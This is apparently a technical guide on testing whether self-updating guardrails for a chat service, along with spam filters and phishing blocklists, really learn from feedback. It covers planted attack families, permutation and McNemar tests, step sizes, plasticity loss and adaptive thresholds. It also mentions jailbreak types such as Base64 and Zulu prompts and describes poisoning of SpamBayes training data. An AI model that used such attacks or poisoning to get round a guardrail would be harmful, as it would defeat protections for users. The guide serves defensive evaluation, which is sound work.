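Suppose feedback has no effect, but an unrelated update makes the guardrail block every request from 20 of the 40 families and none from the rest. By chance, 12 of the 20 blocked families are in the feedback group. The guardrail then blocks 240 of 400 requests in that group and 160 of 400 in the other. If we treated the requests as independent, the 20-point difference would be nearly six standard errors, which looks like overwhelming evidence that feedback worked. But assigning families to groups at random would put at least 12 of the blocked ones in the feedback group 17% of the time.

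Pal and colleagues on Uber's guardrail team similarly keep near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together when they evaluate proposed policies, so that they never test a change on close variants of the examples that inspired it.

A permutation test uses the families directly. Assume that these were the results behind the averages of 75% and 25%:

| Variants blocked | Families with feedback | Families without feedback |
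|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 4 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 2 |
| 20% | 6 | 18 |

If feedback had no effect, each family would have had the same result in either group. The operator can therefore keep the 40 results as they are, reassign the group labels in every possible way, and count how often the difference is at least 50 points. Of the roughly 138 billion ways to choose 20 families out of 40, only 825,286 give a difference that large. That is about 6 in a million, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference.

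Software normally tries about 10,000 random reassignments instead of all 138 billion. The number of families matters much more than the number of requests in each. With three families in each group, only 20 assignments are possible, so even a perfect result would occur by chance 5% of the time.

### Varying the amount of feedback

Six of the 20 families with feedback didn't improve. The update rule may be unable to learn them, but their reports could also have been lost before reaching an update. In the earlier count, only 10.5% of the chat service's signals reached one. We assume that the operator has since fixed the release to the live servers but not the other losses. If those losses hit reports at random, the chance that none of a family's ten reports reaches an update is 0.895 to the power of 10, or 33%, so we would expect six or seven of the 20 families to have had no reports reach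 an update.

The operator can test this explanation by giving different families different numbers of reports. The table has the share of families that should respond if one report in an update is enough, and if the update rule needs three:

| Reports per family | Average number used | Respond if one is enough | Respond if three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 28% | 0.1% |
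| 10 | 1.1 | 67% | 8% |
| 30 | 3.2 | 96% | 62% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 100% | 99.9% |

Fourteen families (70%) responded to ten reports, which fits the guess that one is enough. If three were needed, we would expect only one or two families to respond. If the share stayed at 70% however many more reports the operator sent, that would suggest the gate rejects some families altogether, and the operator should look up the recorded reasons.

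With ten families at each level, these shares would have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so a small difference between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The reports have to differ from one another, because a filter like SpamAssassin would count ten copies of one message as one. More feedback stops helping at some point. The manual for *sa-learn*, SpamAssassin's training program, says that training on more than about 5,000 messages didn't improve accuracy significantly in the developers' tests.

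### Following the response over time

A single check after a week can miss a slow response or one that has already faded. The operator can instead send new variants on several days, along with benign look-alikes of the reported families:

| Days after the reports | Blocked, with feedback | Blocked, without feedback | Benign look-alikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
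| 3 | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| 30 | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| 60 | 28% | 25% | 1% |

The guardrail started to respond between days 1 and 3, and by day 3 it was blocking too much. If it treated the service's 5,000 harmless Base64 requests the same way, it would block 1,500 of them a day, three times the limit in the learning claim. By day 7, it would block only 150 a day. Day 3 would have scored best in a test that included only attacks.

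By day 60, the guardrail has almost returned to its old state. The version log can help explain why. If the current hash matches an earlier version, someone or something rolled the guardrail back. If the hash is new, the latest retraining may have left out the older examples.

A defense may also lose what it learned from planted attack families faster than what it learned from real attacks. When SpamAssassin's database of learned words gets too large, the program deletes the words that haven't appeared in mail for the longest time. The name of an invented poison doesn't appear in anyone's mail, so it would be among the first words deleted.

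### When no family responds

Suppose the operator reports 30 new families that the guardrail has always let through, and it still lets all of them through afterwards. This doesn't prove that the guardrail never learns, but it limits how often it can. If each family has a chance p of producing a response, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

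(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, here 3 / 30, or 10%. The exact bound is 26% with ten trials and 3% with 100. Thirty failures are enough to reject an operator's claim that depends on the guardrail learning most new attacks, but not to rule out that it learns one in 20.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Thirty variants of one attack family are closer to one trial than to 30, and so are 30 families that the operator reports on a single day when the join is broken. It's safer to spread the reports over several weeks.

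The bound also applies only to the amount of feedback in the test. If 10.5% of reports reach an update and the operator sent only one report for each of the 30 families, there would be a 3.6% chance that none of them reached an update. The operator would then see no response even from an update rule that learns from every report it gets. With ten reports per family, the chance that none reach an update is practically zero.

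### Planted phishing sites

The most thorough published test of this kind, *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), examined browser blocklists, which warn people away from websites that steal passwords. With PayPal's permission, the researchers created 2,862 harmless copies of its login page over nine months. They reported the copies to anti-phishing organizations and checked at least every ten minutes whether desktop browsers blocked them. Each batch had 54 sites, which they calculated was enough for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between batches.

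The test uncovered a fault in the feedback path. In five of six rounds, Google's blocklist caught between 98% and 100% of the sites that used no tricks to avoid detection. In the other round, September 2019, it caught 65%, and Microsoft's and Opera's lists also did worse. The researchers confirmed that their reports had arrived, then looked at sites they had reported only to PayPal. Google's list had caught 44% of these in May but caught 9% in September, when no automated checker visited most of them. PayPal acknowledged the problem and fixed it. PayPal's broken checking system was probably a major cause of the drop, though other causes may have contributed.

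In another experiment, the researchers reported one batch of sites through Google's ordinary web form, which accepts only an address, and an identical batch through a browser extension that adds evidence such as a screenshot. Google's list caught 20% of the first batch and 91% of the second. They ran this comparison only once, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

The blocklists were better at blocking addresses already on them than related new ones. When the researchers put new fake pages on domains they had already used, the lists blocked only 4.3% of the addresses immediately. Caution about blocking whole domains is reasonable, because criminals often put fake pages on hacked websites, and blocking the domain would also block the legitimate site.

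Blocking also differed between devices. The researchers made some fake sites visible only to phones. Google's list blocked all of these in desktop Chrome, but none in Chrome or Safari on phones, where the victims would have been. An operator whose filter runs in several apps should therefore send test requests through each one.

These figures are several years old and don't describe today's blocklists, but the method is still useful. In *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*, the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), which runs a large exchange for phishing reports, describes a plan to measure continuously how long blocklists take to act on reported sites. The plan builds on *PhishFarm*, an earlier test in which researchers reported subsets of 2,380 fake sites to ten organizations. Oest and colleagues point out that each subset was reported to only one organization, so the test couldn't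 clearly distinguish a blocklist that never received a report from one that received it and didn't act.

### How quickly guardrails learned in published tests

For language-model guardrails, the published measurements come from simulations. Yang and colleagues tested how quickly AdaptiveGuard learns to detect ten types of jailbreak. For each type, they held out 50 prompts for testing and used the other 50 or so for updates. At each update step, the guardrail classified one attack prompt, trained on it with the correct label, and was then tested on the 50 held-out prompts.

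AdaptiveGuard took 2 to 38 steps to reach its best score, with a median of 2. LlamaGuard, trained the same way, took 4 to 44, with a median of 4. Both guardrails learned fixed-template attacks fastest. They were slower on Base64 and Zulu prompts, where they often levelled off at a lower score. The number of steps doesn't measure how good the best score is.

The number of steps is a poor predictor of how long learning would take in production. A step took AdaptiveGuard 0.6 seconds, so 38 steps would take 23 seconds. But the chat service gets fewer than eight signals a day about missed Base64 attacks, and it currently loses so many of them that collecting 38 usable ones would take almost seven weeks. The simulation also left out the prompts that AdaptiveGuard's trigger had missed.

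A bigger problem is that every update prompt was harmful, so a guardrail could do well on the test by learning to block more prompts, safe or not. Yang and colleagues checked for this with 314 safe and 640 unsafe prompts in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 of about 85 on these, and LlamaGuard-8B ended at 80. But if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, as is usual, a guardrail that blocked all 954 prompts would also score 80.

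When the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of a small added set, it blocked every test attack, but its F1 fell to exactly that level, so it may have been blocking nearly everything. The lighter updates clearly avoided this. However, the researchers didn't test harmless Base64 prompts or attack types for which AdaptiveGuard had received no feedback, so we can't tell whether it learned to recognize Base64 attacks or to block any prompt in Base64.

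Slater's test of SISF, the self-improving defense, comes closer to the design that uses unseen variants. The defense processed 260 harmful prompts and wrote 159 rules. Slater then stopped it from learning and sent it 260 new harmful prompts and 260 harmless ones. The rules blocked 178 of the harmful prompts (68.5%) and 6 of the harmless ones (2.3%). Since the defense had started with no rules, all 178 blocks came from what it had learned. Only 45 of the 159 rules matched any of the new attacks.

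The 68.5% probably overstates how well the rules would handle a new kind of attack. Both halves came from one public list of direct harmful requests, and Slater split the list by position, not by family, so close variants could appear in both. Slater didn't test encoded prompts or attacks spread over several messages. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests, not ones that resemble harmful requests. One of the rules blocks any request for instructions to "pick a lock", which would include questions from people locked out of their own homes.

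### Keeping the test realistic

Test accounts can spoil the result if the system treats them more leniently or more strictly than customer accounts. Many companies exempt their own staff from filters, and a planted attack from an exempt account will get through regardless of what the guardrail has learned. A new account that reports ten attacks in an hour may look like an attempt at manipulation, and the gate may reject its reports. The operator should use accounts with ordinary histories and the same settings as customer accounts.

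Oest and colleagues sent each email report from a different address for this reason. But their direct reports to Google went through a private channel that skipped the usual screening for fake reports, so members of the public might have got a slower or weaker response. They also told PayPal about the experiment to save its staff from investigating the fake sites. PayPal said this didn't affect how it treated them.

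The operator should also limit the number of planted reports. Twenty families with ten reports each make 200, half of what the chat service normally receives in a day. If the operator reports two families a day, planted reports make up about 5% of the signals. The operator should count the days separately for each family and test an unreported family on the same schedule.

Some of the unseen variants may receive feedback by accident, for example when an analyst notices one and labels it. Each release lists the identifiers of the signals it was based on, so the operator can search for these cases and exclude the affected families. The operator should keep the list of planted requests where neither the guardrail nor the gate can read it.

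### Removing the test data

Planted requests distort the service's statistics. A round of 800 variants would raise the day's apparent attack count from 2,000 to 2,800, so the operator should exclude them when calculating recall or deciding whether an attack wave is under way. Planted requests can also leave traces outside the training data. For some versions of its filter, the Apache SpamAssassin project advised administrators who used the automatic whitelist to send the GTUBE test string from a throwaway account or delete the whitelist file afterwards.

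How to undo the training depends on the filter. In SISF, a person can switch off individual rules. SpamAssassin has a `--forget` option that reverses the training on particular messages. It can also restore a backup from before the test, but this erases all the genuine feedback that has arrived since. If a guardrail has changed its weights, its operator has to go back to the version from before the test and retrain it on the same feedback without the planted requests.

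The operator should then send one more set of variants. If the guardrail blocks about 25% in both groups, the removal worked. If it still blocks 75% in the families that had feedback, some of the planted examples remain in use, perhaps in a cache or a second copy of the training data.

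## Telling a filter that has settled from one that has stopped learning

Suppose the chat service's recall has been 75% every day for a month. The chart would look the same whether the guardrail had converged and had little left to correct, had stalled, or was still learning every day, just fast enough to keep up with the attackers.

### Comparing the served version with a frozen copy

The operator can run a frozen copy of the filter from the start of the month on the same traffic as the live version and count the requests on which the two disagree, which requires no labels. The web page *Human Analysis of the System* reproduces a recommendation from Google's rules for machine learning to measure how far a new model's results differ from production before any users see them. Here the operator compares the live version with an old one instead.

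Suppose the versions disagree on 2,400 of the day's million requests. The served version blocks 1,400 of these, and the frozen copy blocks the other 1,000. These differences could matter a lot even though the versions agree on 99.76% of requests, because the service gets only 2,000 attacks a day.

Researchers call the share of changed verdicts churn, and it is a poor measure of quality. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models that are right 90% and 91% of the time. They could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. Retraining can also change verdicts by chance. To measure this effect, the operator can train two versions on identical data with different random starting values. If those also disagree on about 2,400 requests, the feedback may have contributed nothing.

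To measure the gain, reviewers label a random 20% of the disagreements without knowing which version blocked them:

| | Blocked only by the served version | Blocked only by the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed | 280 | 200 |
| Attacks found | 72 | 12 |
| Harmless requests found | 208 | 188 |

Each reviewed request represents five requests. The served version blocks about 5 × (72 − 12) = 300 more attacks a day than the frozen copy, and about 5 × (208 − 188) = 100 more harmless requests. If the served version blocks 1,500 of the 2,000 attacks, the frozen copy would block 1,200, a recall of 60%. The guardrail had been learning all month while the attacks got harder.

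McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for comparing two classifiers on the same cases, checks whether such a difference could be luck. It uses only the cases where one version is right and the other wrong:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the counts for the two versions. If the versions were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the attacks, it is 60² / 84 = 43, so luck is a very poor explanation. For the harmless requests, it is 20² / 396 = 1.0, so the increase in false positives may be due to luck.

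Reviewing only disagreements saves a great deal of work, since a random sample of 480 requests from all traffic would contain about one disagreement. But changes that cancel out still make a real improvement harder to detect, as Cormier, Milani Fard and Gupta point out in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a test on 500 cases had only about a 25% chance of detecting a real difference between two models, while a test on 2,000 cases had an almost 80% chance. If the models had agreed on 97.5% of cases, 500 would have been enough.

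### What zero disagreement means

The two versions can agree on a full day's traffic whether their decisions are good or bad. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that repeated runs of a deterministic training program produce models with zero churn (no disagreement between their predictions), however inaccurate those models are.

A sample can also miss the disagreements. If 10,000 random requests turn up none, there could still be about 300 in a million by the rule of three used for planted attacks, the same number as the extra attacks the guardrail blocked in the example above. It's better to run the frozen copy on all traffic, or at least on all requests of the kind the feedback concerned.

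When the count really is zero, the files and scores narrow down the explanation:

| What the operator finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The two versions have the same hash | No update went live, or the "frozen" copy is receiving updates too |
| The hashes differ but every score is the same | The update changed something that these requests don't use, such as a rule that matches none of them |
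| The scores differ slightly but no verdict does | The updates are very small, or there was little to correct |

Only a filter's mistakes can show whether it has converged or stopped learning. In the chat service, about two reports of missed attacks a day go into filter updates, or 60 a month. If the version in production still lets through 55 of those 60 attacks, the filter should have changed in response to the feedback but didn't. If the service has few confirmed mistakes, and random reviews also find few, the filter has probably converged.

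When labels reach the update rule and the filter still repeats the same mistakes, the update rule itself is the likeliest culprit.

### Steps that shrink too fast

Many update rules take smaller steps as examples accumulate, so that one odd example can't undo what the filter has learned. If the steps shrink too fast, the filter practically stops learning.

"Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook" (2014) compared five ways of setting the step size for a logistic regression, a model that adds up one weight for each feature of an ad and converts the total into a probability. The worst method divided each weight's step by n, the number of examples that weight had already learned from. The best method adjusted the step for the size of each weight's past gradients, and had almost 5% less prediction error. Dividing by √n, or keeping the step constant, came close to the best.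 The engineers concluded that dividing by n had ended training too early, while the weights were still poor.

Suppose a weight has already learned from 10,000 examples, and the next 10,000 all push it in the same direction with a gradient of 1. The furthest it can move is:

- With a step of 0.01/n: 0.01 × ln(20,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.007
- With a step of 0.01/√n: 0.02 × (√20,000 − √10,000) ≈ 0.83

The weight can move about 120 times as far with the second method as with the first. The 50 labels in the chat service's learning claim would move it by at most 0.00005 with the first method and 0.005 with the second.

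A step of 0.01/n nevertheless meets the classical conditions for convergence, which Robbins and Monro published in 1951. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) gives them: the steps must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number. A step of 0.01/√n fails the second condition. But the conditions assume a target that stays still, and they allow the sum of the steps to grow very slowly. With a step of 0.01/n, moving the weight by 1 after the first 10,000 examples would take about 10⁴⁷ more.

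The step size for a common feature shrinks quickly. If the chat service trains on every request that passes, a feature for Base64 gets over 5,000 examples a day, nearly all of them harmless. By the time attackers start using Base64, the steps may be too small to change the feature's weight much. To test for this, engineers can train two copies of the filter on the same recent labels, one with the current step size and one with the original. If only the second copy learns, the steps have become too small.

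### Saturation, clipping and dead zones

A filter can also have a normal step size and still get almost no push from its mistakes. Many models squeeze their output into a probability p between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. If training minimizes half the squared error, the push from a missed attack is

(1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

An attack that the filter scored at 0.4 gives a push of 0.144, but one that it scored at 0.001, or almost certainly harmless, gives a push of only 0.001, so the filter learns least from its most confident mistakes. The usual remedy is to train with logarithmic loss, which makes the push 1 − p, or 0.999 for the second attack. Neurons inside a network can saturate in the same way, so engineers should log the gradient's size for each confirmed mistake whatever loss they use.

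Clipping limits how far one update can move the filter. This is a sensible protection against bad data, but it slows learning. If each update can move a weight by only 0.01, moving it by 1 takes at least 100 updates. A limit on the total range can stop learning completely. If the blocking threshold can move only between 0.5 and 0.7, then once it reaches 0.5, feedback that should make the filter stricter has no effect, although the update job still runs every night and reports success. The operator should count how many updates hit a limit, because a threshold that has been exactly 0.500 for three weeks is unlikely to have converged there.

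A dead zone is a range of errors that the update rule ignores. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe its use in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that designs self-adjusting controllers, where it lets an algorithm stop adjusting once its error is small enough. But suppose the chat service retrains only when the daily miss rate rises by at least two percentage points. If a new kind of attack is tried 20 times a day and always gets through, it raises the miss rate by one point. The guardrail would never respond to it, and 600 attacks a month would succeed.

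### Neural networks that become harder to train

Neural networks that keep training on new material can gradually lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, where a network gets worse at old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The difficulty stayed the same, so a drop in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. By the 2,000th task, networks that had got up to 88% of test images right in early tasks did about as badly as a simple linear model, or worse.

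In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added classes of images five at a time and compared a network that kept training with one trained from scratch on the same data. At first, the older network did better because of its experience. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its neurons had become nearly inactive. They prevented the problem by occasionally resetting a few of the least-used neurons to random values. A penalty on large weights also often helped, while some popular training methods, including the Adam optimizer, made the problem worse.

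Newer work has found the same problem in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest began to decline after the first rotation, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The researchers estimate that doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8.

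It's less clear how much sudden changes matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found that networks lost much less of their ability to learn when one task blended gradually into the next. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that three of their smaller models lost some of this ability even when trained on a constant mix of languages. However, on the constant mix, their 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to become worse at learning than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. The two studies are compatible if sudden changes speed up the loss but aren't its only cause.

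Loss of plasticity is probably not the first thing to suspect in a guardrail. The 83-million-parameter model had trained on 280 billion tokens before it declined. If the chat service's 42 usable signals a day contain 500 tokens each, the service would take over 30,000 years to collect that many. This comparison is rough because real updates often add generated examples and go over the same data many times. Filters with linear models probably don't lose plasticity at all, according to earlier experiments cited in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024).

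For a large network that has had hundreds of updates, the operator can test whether it still learns well by training a copy that is later discarded. Every few months, engineers train a copy of the served version on the same 50 unfamiliar attacks and record how many it needs before it blocks 80% of similar ones. They do the same with a network trained from scratch on the guardrail's whole history. If the served version used to need 20 attacks and now needs 45, while the fresh network needs 20, the served version has lost plasticity. Counting inactive neurons is easier but less reliable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that neither this count nor average weight size consistently tracked the loss of plasticity.

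### Too little variety in the attacks

A filter can also stop improving because its traffic no longer contains the information it needs. Suppose a filter adds up two weights, one for requests that contain Base64 and one for requests over 500 characters, and blocks any total above 1. Every labelled attack so far has had both features, and every labelled harmless request has had neither. Feedback can then teach the filter what the two weights should add up to, for example 4, but not how to divide that total:

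| Weights (Base64, length) | Long Base64 attack | Short Base64 attack | Long harmless essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4, blocked | 4, blocked | 0, passed |
| 2 and 2 | 4, blocked | 2, blocked | 2, blocked |
| 0 and 4 | 4, blocked | 0, passed | 4, blocked |

All three filters classify every labelled request correctly, so their error charts would be flat at zero. But they would behave very differently once attackers shortened their prompts.

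Adaptive control has a name for the missing condition: persistent excitation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives a definition for continuous signals. For separate requests it becomes

(1/T) × Σ |x_t · v| ≥ ε for every direction v

Here x_t is the list of features of request t, and v is any unit-length direction in which the weights could move. The sum covers T consecutive requests, and the condition must hold for every such run with the same ε > 0. In the example, the condition fails when v raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, because the two changes cancel out in every request.

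Boyd and Sastry (1986) proved in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* that, for one common type of controller, the parameters reach their correct values if the input signal "contains enough frequencies". Otherwise they still settle, but possibly on wrong values. In *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a method that identifies which parameter directions can be learned from the data and learns only those. These results are for linear models, so they are only a guide for a guardrail built on a neural network.

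A filter that receives few attacks will often fail to meet this condition. With 1,000 features, it needs at least 1,000 labelled requests to cover every direction. At 42 a day, the chat service would take 24 days to collect them, and in practice much longer, because many requests are alike. If the filter gives less weight to old examples, it can also lose coverage of directions that those examples provided.

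For the same reason, a quiet month doesn't show that the filter has converged. Random errors in the labels can slowly push the weights in directions that current traffic doesn't correct, and the filter then makes many mistakes at once when a different attack arrives. Cao and colleagues mention these sudden bursts of errors, called bursting, as a known problem in adaptive systems without persistent excitation. Planted attacks, such as short Base64 requests, can supply the missing variety.

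### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some defenses adjust only a threshold and leave the model unchanged. One well-studied method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It aims to keep the long-run error rate at a chosen level α, even if the data change unpredictably.

Suppose the chat service wants to miss 10% of attacks, so α = 0.1, and treats each labelled attack as one step. The guardrail compares the attack's score with a stored set of scores from earlier attacks. It lets the attack through if the score is among the lowest share α_t of that set. The method then updates this share:

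α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the guardrail missed the attack and 0 if it blocked it, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the guardrail stricter. A block raises α_t by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when the guardrail blocks nine attacks for every one it misses.

The proof of the guarantee is short. If α_t falls below 0, the guardrail blocks everything, so it makes no more errors and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the guardrail passes everything, so every attack is an error and α_t falls. Since one step is always smaller than γ, α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates gives

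α_(T+1) = α_1 + γ × (Tα − number of errors)

If we solve this for the error rate and use the limits on α_t, we get

|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

With α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, the right side is 0.905 / 50, or about 0.02, so the guardrail will have missed between 8% and 12% of the labelled attacks. After 1,000 steps the bound is 0.18, which is too loose to be much use, and after 100 steps it is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing.

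The guarantee also covers only the average, so a guardrail that misses 10% of attacks overall could miss every attack of one kind. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the one from ordinary conformal methods, which assume that the order of the data doesn't matter.

Meeting the bound doesn't show that the detector has improved, because the proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. A detector that gave every request a random score would also miss 10% of attacks in the long run, by blocking about 90% of all traffic. In the chat service, that would be almost 900,000 false positives a day. If an update damages the model, the threshold compensates and the miss rate returns to 10%, but false positives might rise from 10,000 to 30,000. The operator therefore has to track false positives at a fixed miss rate and compare them with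 those of a frozen copy of the detector whose threshold adjusts in the same way.

### The traces of lost feedback

With a self-adjusting threshold, it matters a lot how the feedback gets lost. If the software skips every label, α_t stays exactly where it was. If it records every attack as "no error", α_t climbs in a straight line and the guardrail becomes more permissive. A third fault is probably more common: blocked attacks get labels but missed ones don't, because nobody reports them. Starting from 0.1, and assuming that the attacks' scores keep the same distribution, α_t would be:

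| Fault | After 100 attacks | After 1,000 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| All labels skipped | exactly 0.10 | exactly 0.10 | exactly 0.10 |
| Every attack recorded as "no error" | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Only missed attacks skipped | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

α_t keeps changing when the rule is working, so a perfectly flat line means that the rule isn't running or gets no labels. The value of 1.10 is impossible when the feedback is correct, because α_t then can't exceed 1.005. An alarm set at 1.005 would go off after about 1,810 attacks, when the guardrail was already letting nearly everything through, and in the last row it would never go off.

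Counting successes in a row works much faster. If the guardrail misses 10% of attacks, the chance of 100 labelled attacks in a row without a miss is about 1 in 38,000. An alarm triggered by such a run would catch both faults in the bottom rows while α_t was still about 0.15.

### An adaptive threshold in a driving simulation

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to a simulated car that has to reach goals without hitting obstacles. A neural network estimates how safe the next action is. If the estimate is below a threshold, the filter hands control from the driving program to a more cautious one. After each action, the filter compares that estimate with a new one based on what the car then observes, and raises the threshold if the first was too optimistic. Only the threshold adapts, while the network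 stays the same.

In the harder of two simulations, the averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps were:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive threshold with α = 0.2 cut unsafe steps by three quarters compared with the fixed one and reached at least as many goals. But "unsafe" here means that the network's own safety estimate was below zero, not that the car hit something. If the network wrongly rates a situation as safe both before and after an action, the filter records no error and doesn't adapt. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and assume that errors in the estimate correlate with real changes in safety. The car also gets feedback after every step, which a guardrail almost never does.

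### Corrections that overshoot

A filter can keep changing without improving. It becomes too strict and users complain, so it loosens until attacks get through, then tightens again. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size γ can make their method swing between too cautious and not cautious enough, while a very small γ makes it behave like a fixed threshold.

Delay makes the swings worse. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that one of the earliest adaptive controllers, from 1958, could become unstable when its adjustments lagged too far behind the errors it measured. A filter whose labels arrive late has the same problem, because it keeps correcting a mistake it has already fixed.

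Suppose the best threshold for the chat service is 0.60 and the current one is 0.50. Every day, the update closes a fraction k of the gap, but the feedback describes the gap as it was d days ago:

gap tomorrow = gap today − k × (gap d days ago)

The threshold then develops like this:

| k | Delay d | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
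| 0.5 | 2 days | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 2 days | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 2 days | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With a two-day delay, closing half the gap each day (k = 0.5) makes the threshold overshoot, though the swings slowly die out. With k = 0.8 the swings grow, and with k = 0.1 the threshold approaches 0.60 slowly and never overshoots.

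In this simple model, the swings die out only if k is less than 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2)), with the angle in radians. That limit is 0.62 for a two-day delay, 0.21 for seven days and 0.11 for 14 days. To avoid any overshoot with a 14-day delay, k has to be below about 0.025, so the filter would need about three weeks to close half the gap. Getting labels sooner is therefore often better than tuning the step size.

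Swings in the block rate can come from the updates or from changes in traffic as attackers come and go. Comparing the served version with the frozen copy can show which is responsible. If both block rates rise and fall on the same days, the traffic is causing the swings, but if only the served version's rate swings, the updates are. The timing is another clue, because swings near the stability limit repeat every 4d + 2 days for a delay of d days. That is 10 days for a two-day delay and 58 days for a 14-day delay.

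An operator who counts disagreements with only one frozen copy can mistake these swings for learning. If the threshold swings back and forth every ten days, today's version disagrees with the one from five days ago on many requests but agrees with the one from ten days ago on nearly all of them. Comparing today's version with several older ones reveals the pattern. The operator can also send a fixed set of borderline requests through each day's version and count how many verdicts change and then change back. To confirm the cause, engineers can replay the same month with half the step size. If the updates were overshooting, the swings will shrink or disappear.

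## Checking that the filter is learning the right lesson

A filter can learn from every planted attack, beat its frozen copy on this month's threats, and still get worse overall. There are four common causes. People mislabel some requests by accident. The filter's own decisions shape the labels it later learns from. Someone deliberately sends misleading feedback, which researchers call poisoning. Even with good feedback, the filter can forget older threats while learning new ones.

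### Wrong and self-confirming labels

A small error rate can do a lot of damage when one kind of label is rare. About 42 of the chat service's labels reach an update each day. Roughly 40 mark blocked requests as harmless, and two mark missed attacks as harmful. If 5% of the "harmless" labels are wrong, the guardrail learns from as many mislabeled attacks as correctly labeled ones, two of each per day. A second reviewer could check all 40 "harmless" labels in about 80 minutes, at two minutes each.

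A self-confirming label comes from the filter's own verdict, either directly, as in SpamAssassin's suspected autolearning loop, or through people's reactions to that verdict. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how people's reactions can have this effect in a spam filter. Users notice spam in their inbox and correct it, but they are less likely to notice a legitimate message that the filter has put in the spam folder. Their corrections therefore mostly push the filter toward blocking more.

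An operator can test for such a loop by deliberately introducing a mistake into a test copy of the filter. Suppose engineers make the copy wrongly block 100 harmless requests a day about knitting, then run ten rounds of updates. The copy will end up wrongly blocking about 11 requests a day if each round reduces the error by a fifth, or about 620 if each round increases it by a fifth. The test works best when software assigns the labels, because recorded traffic contains no complaints about blocks that happened only in the test copy.

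### Misleading messages in a spam filter's training data

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. They assumed that an outsider could get messages into the training data, but only with the label "spam". When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make most users switch it off. Checking the labels wouldn't have helped, because the messages really were spam.

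The researchers' defense, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test messages.
4. Repeat with five different samples, and reject the new message if the average increase is too large.

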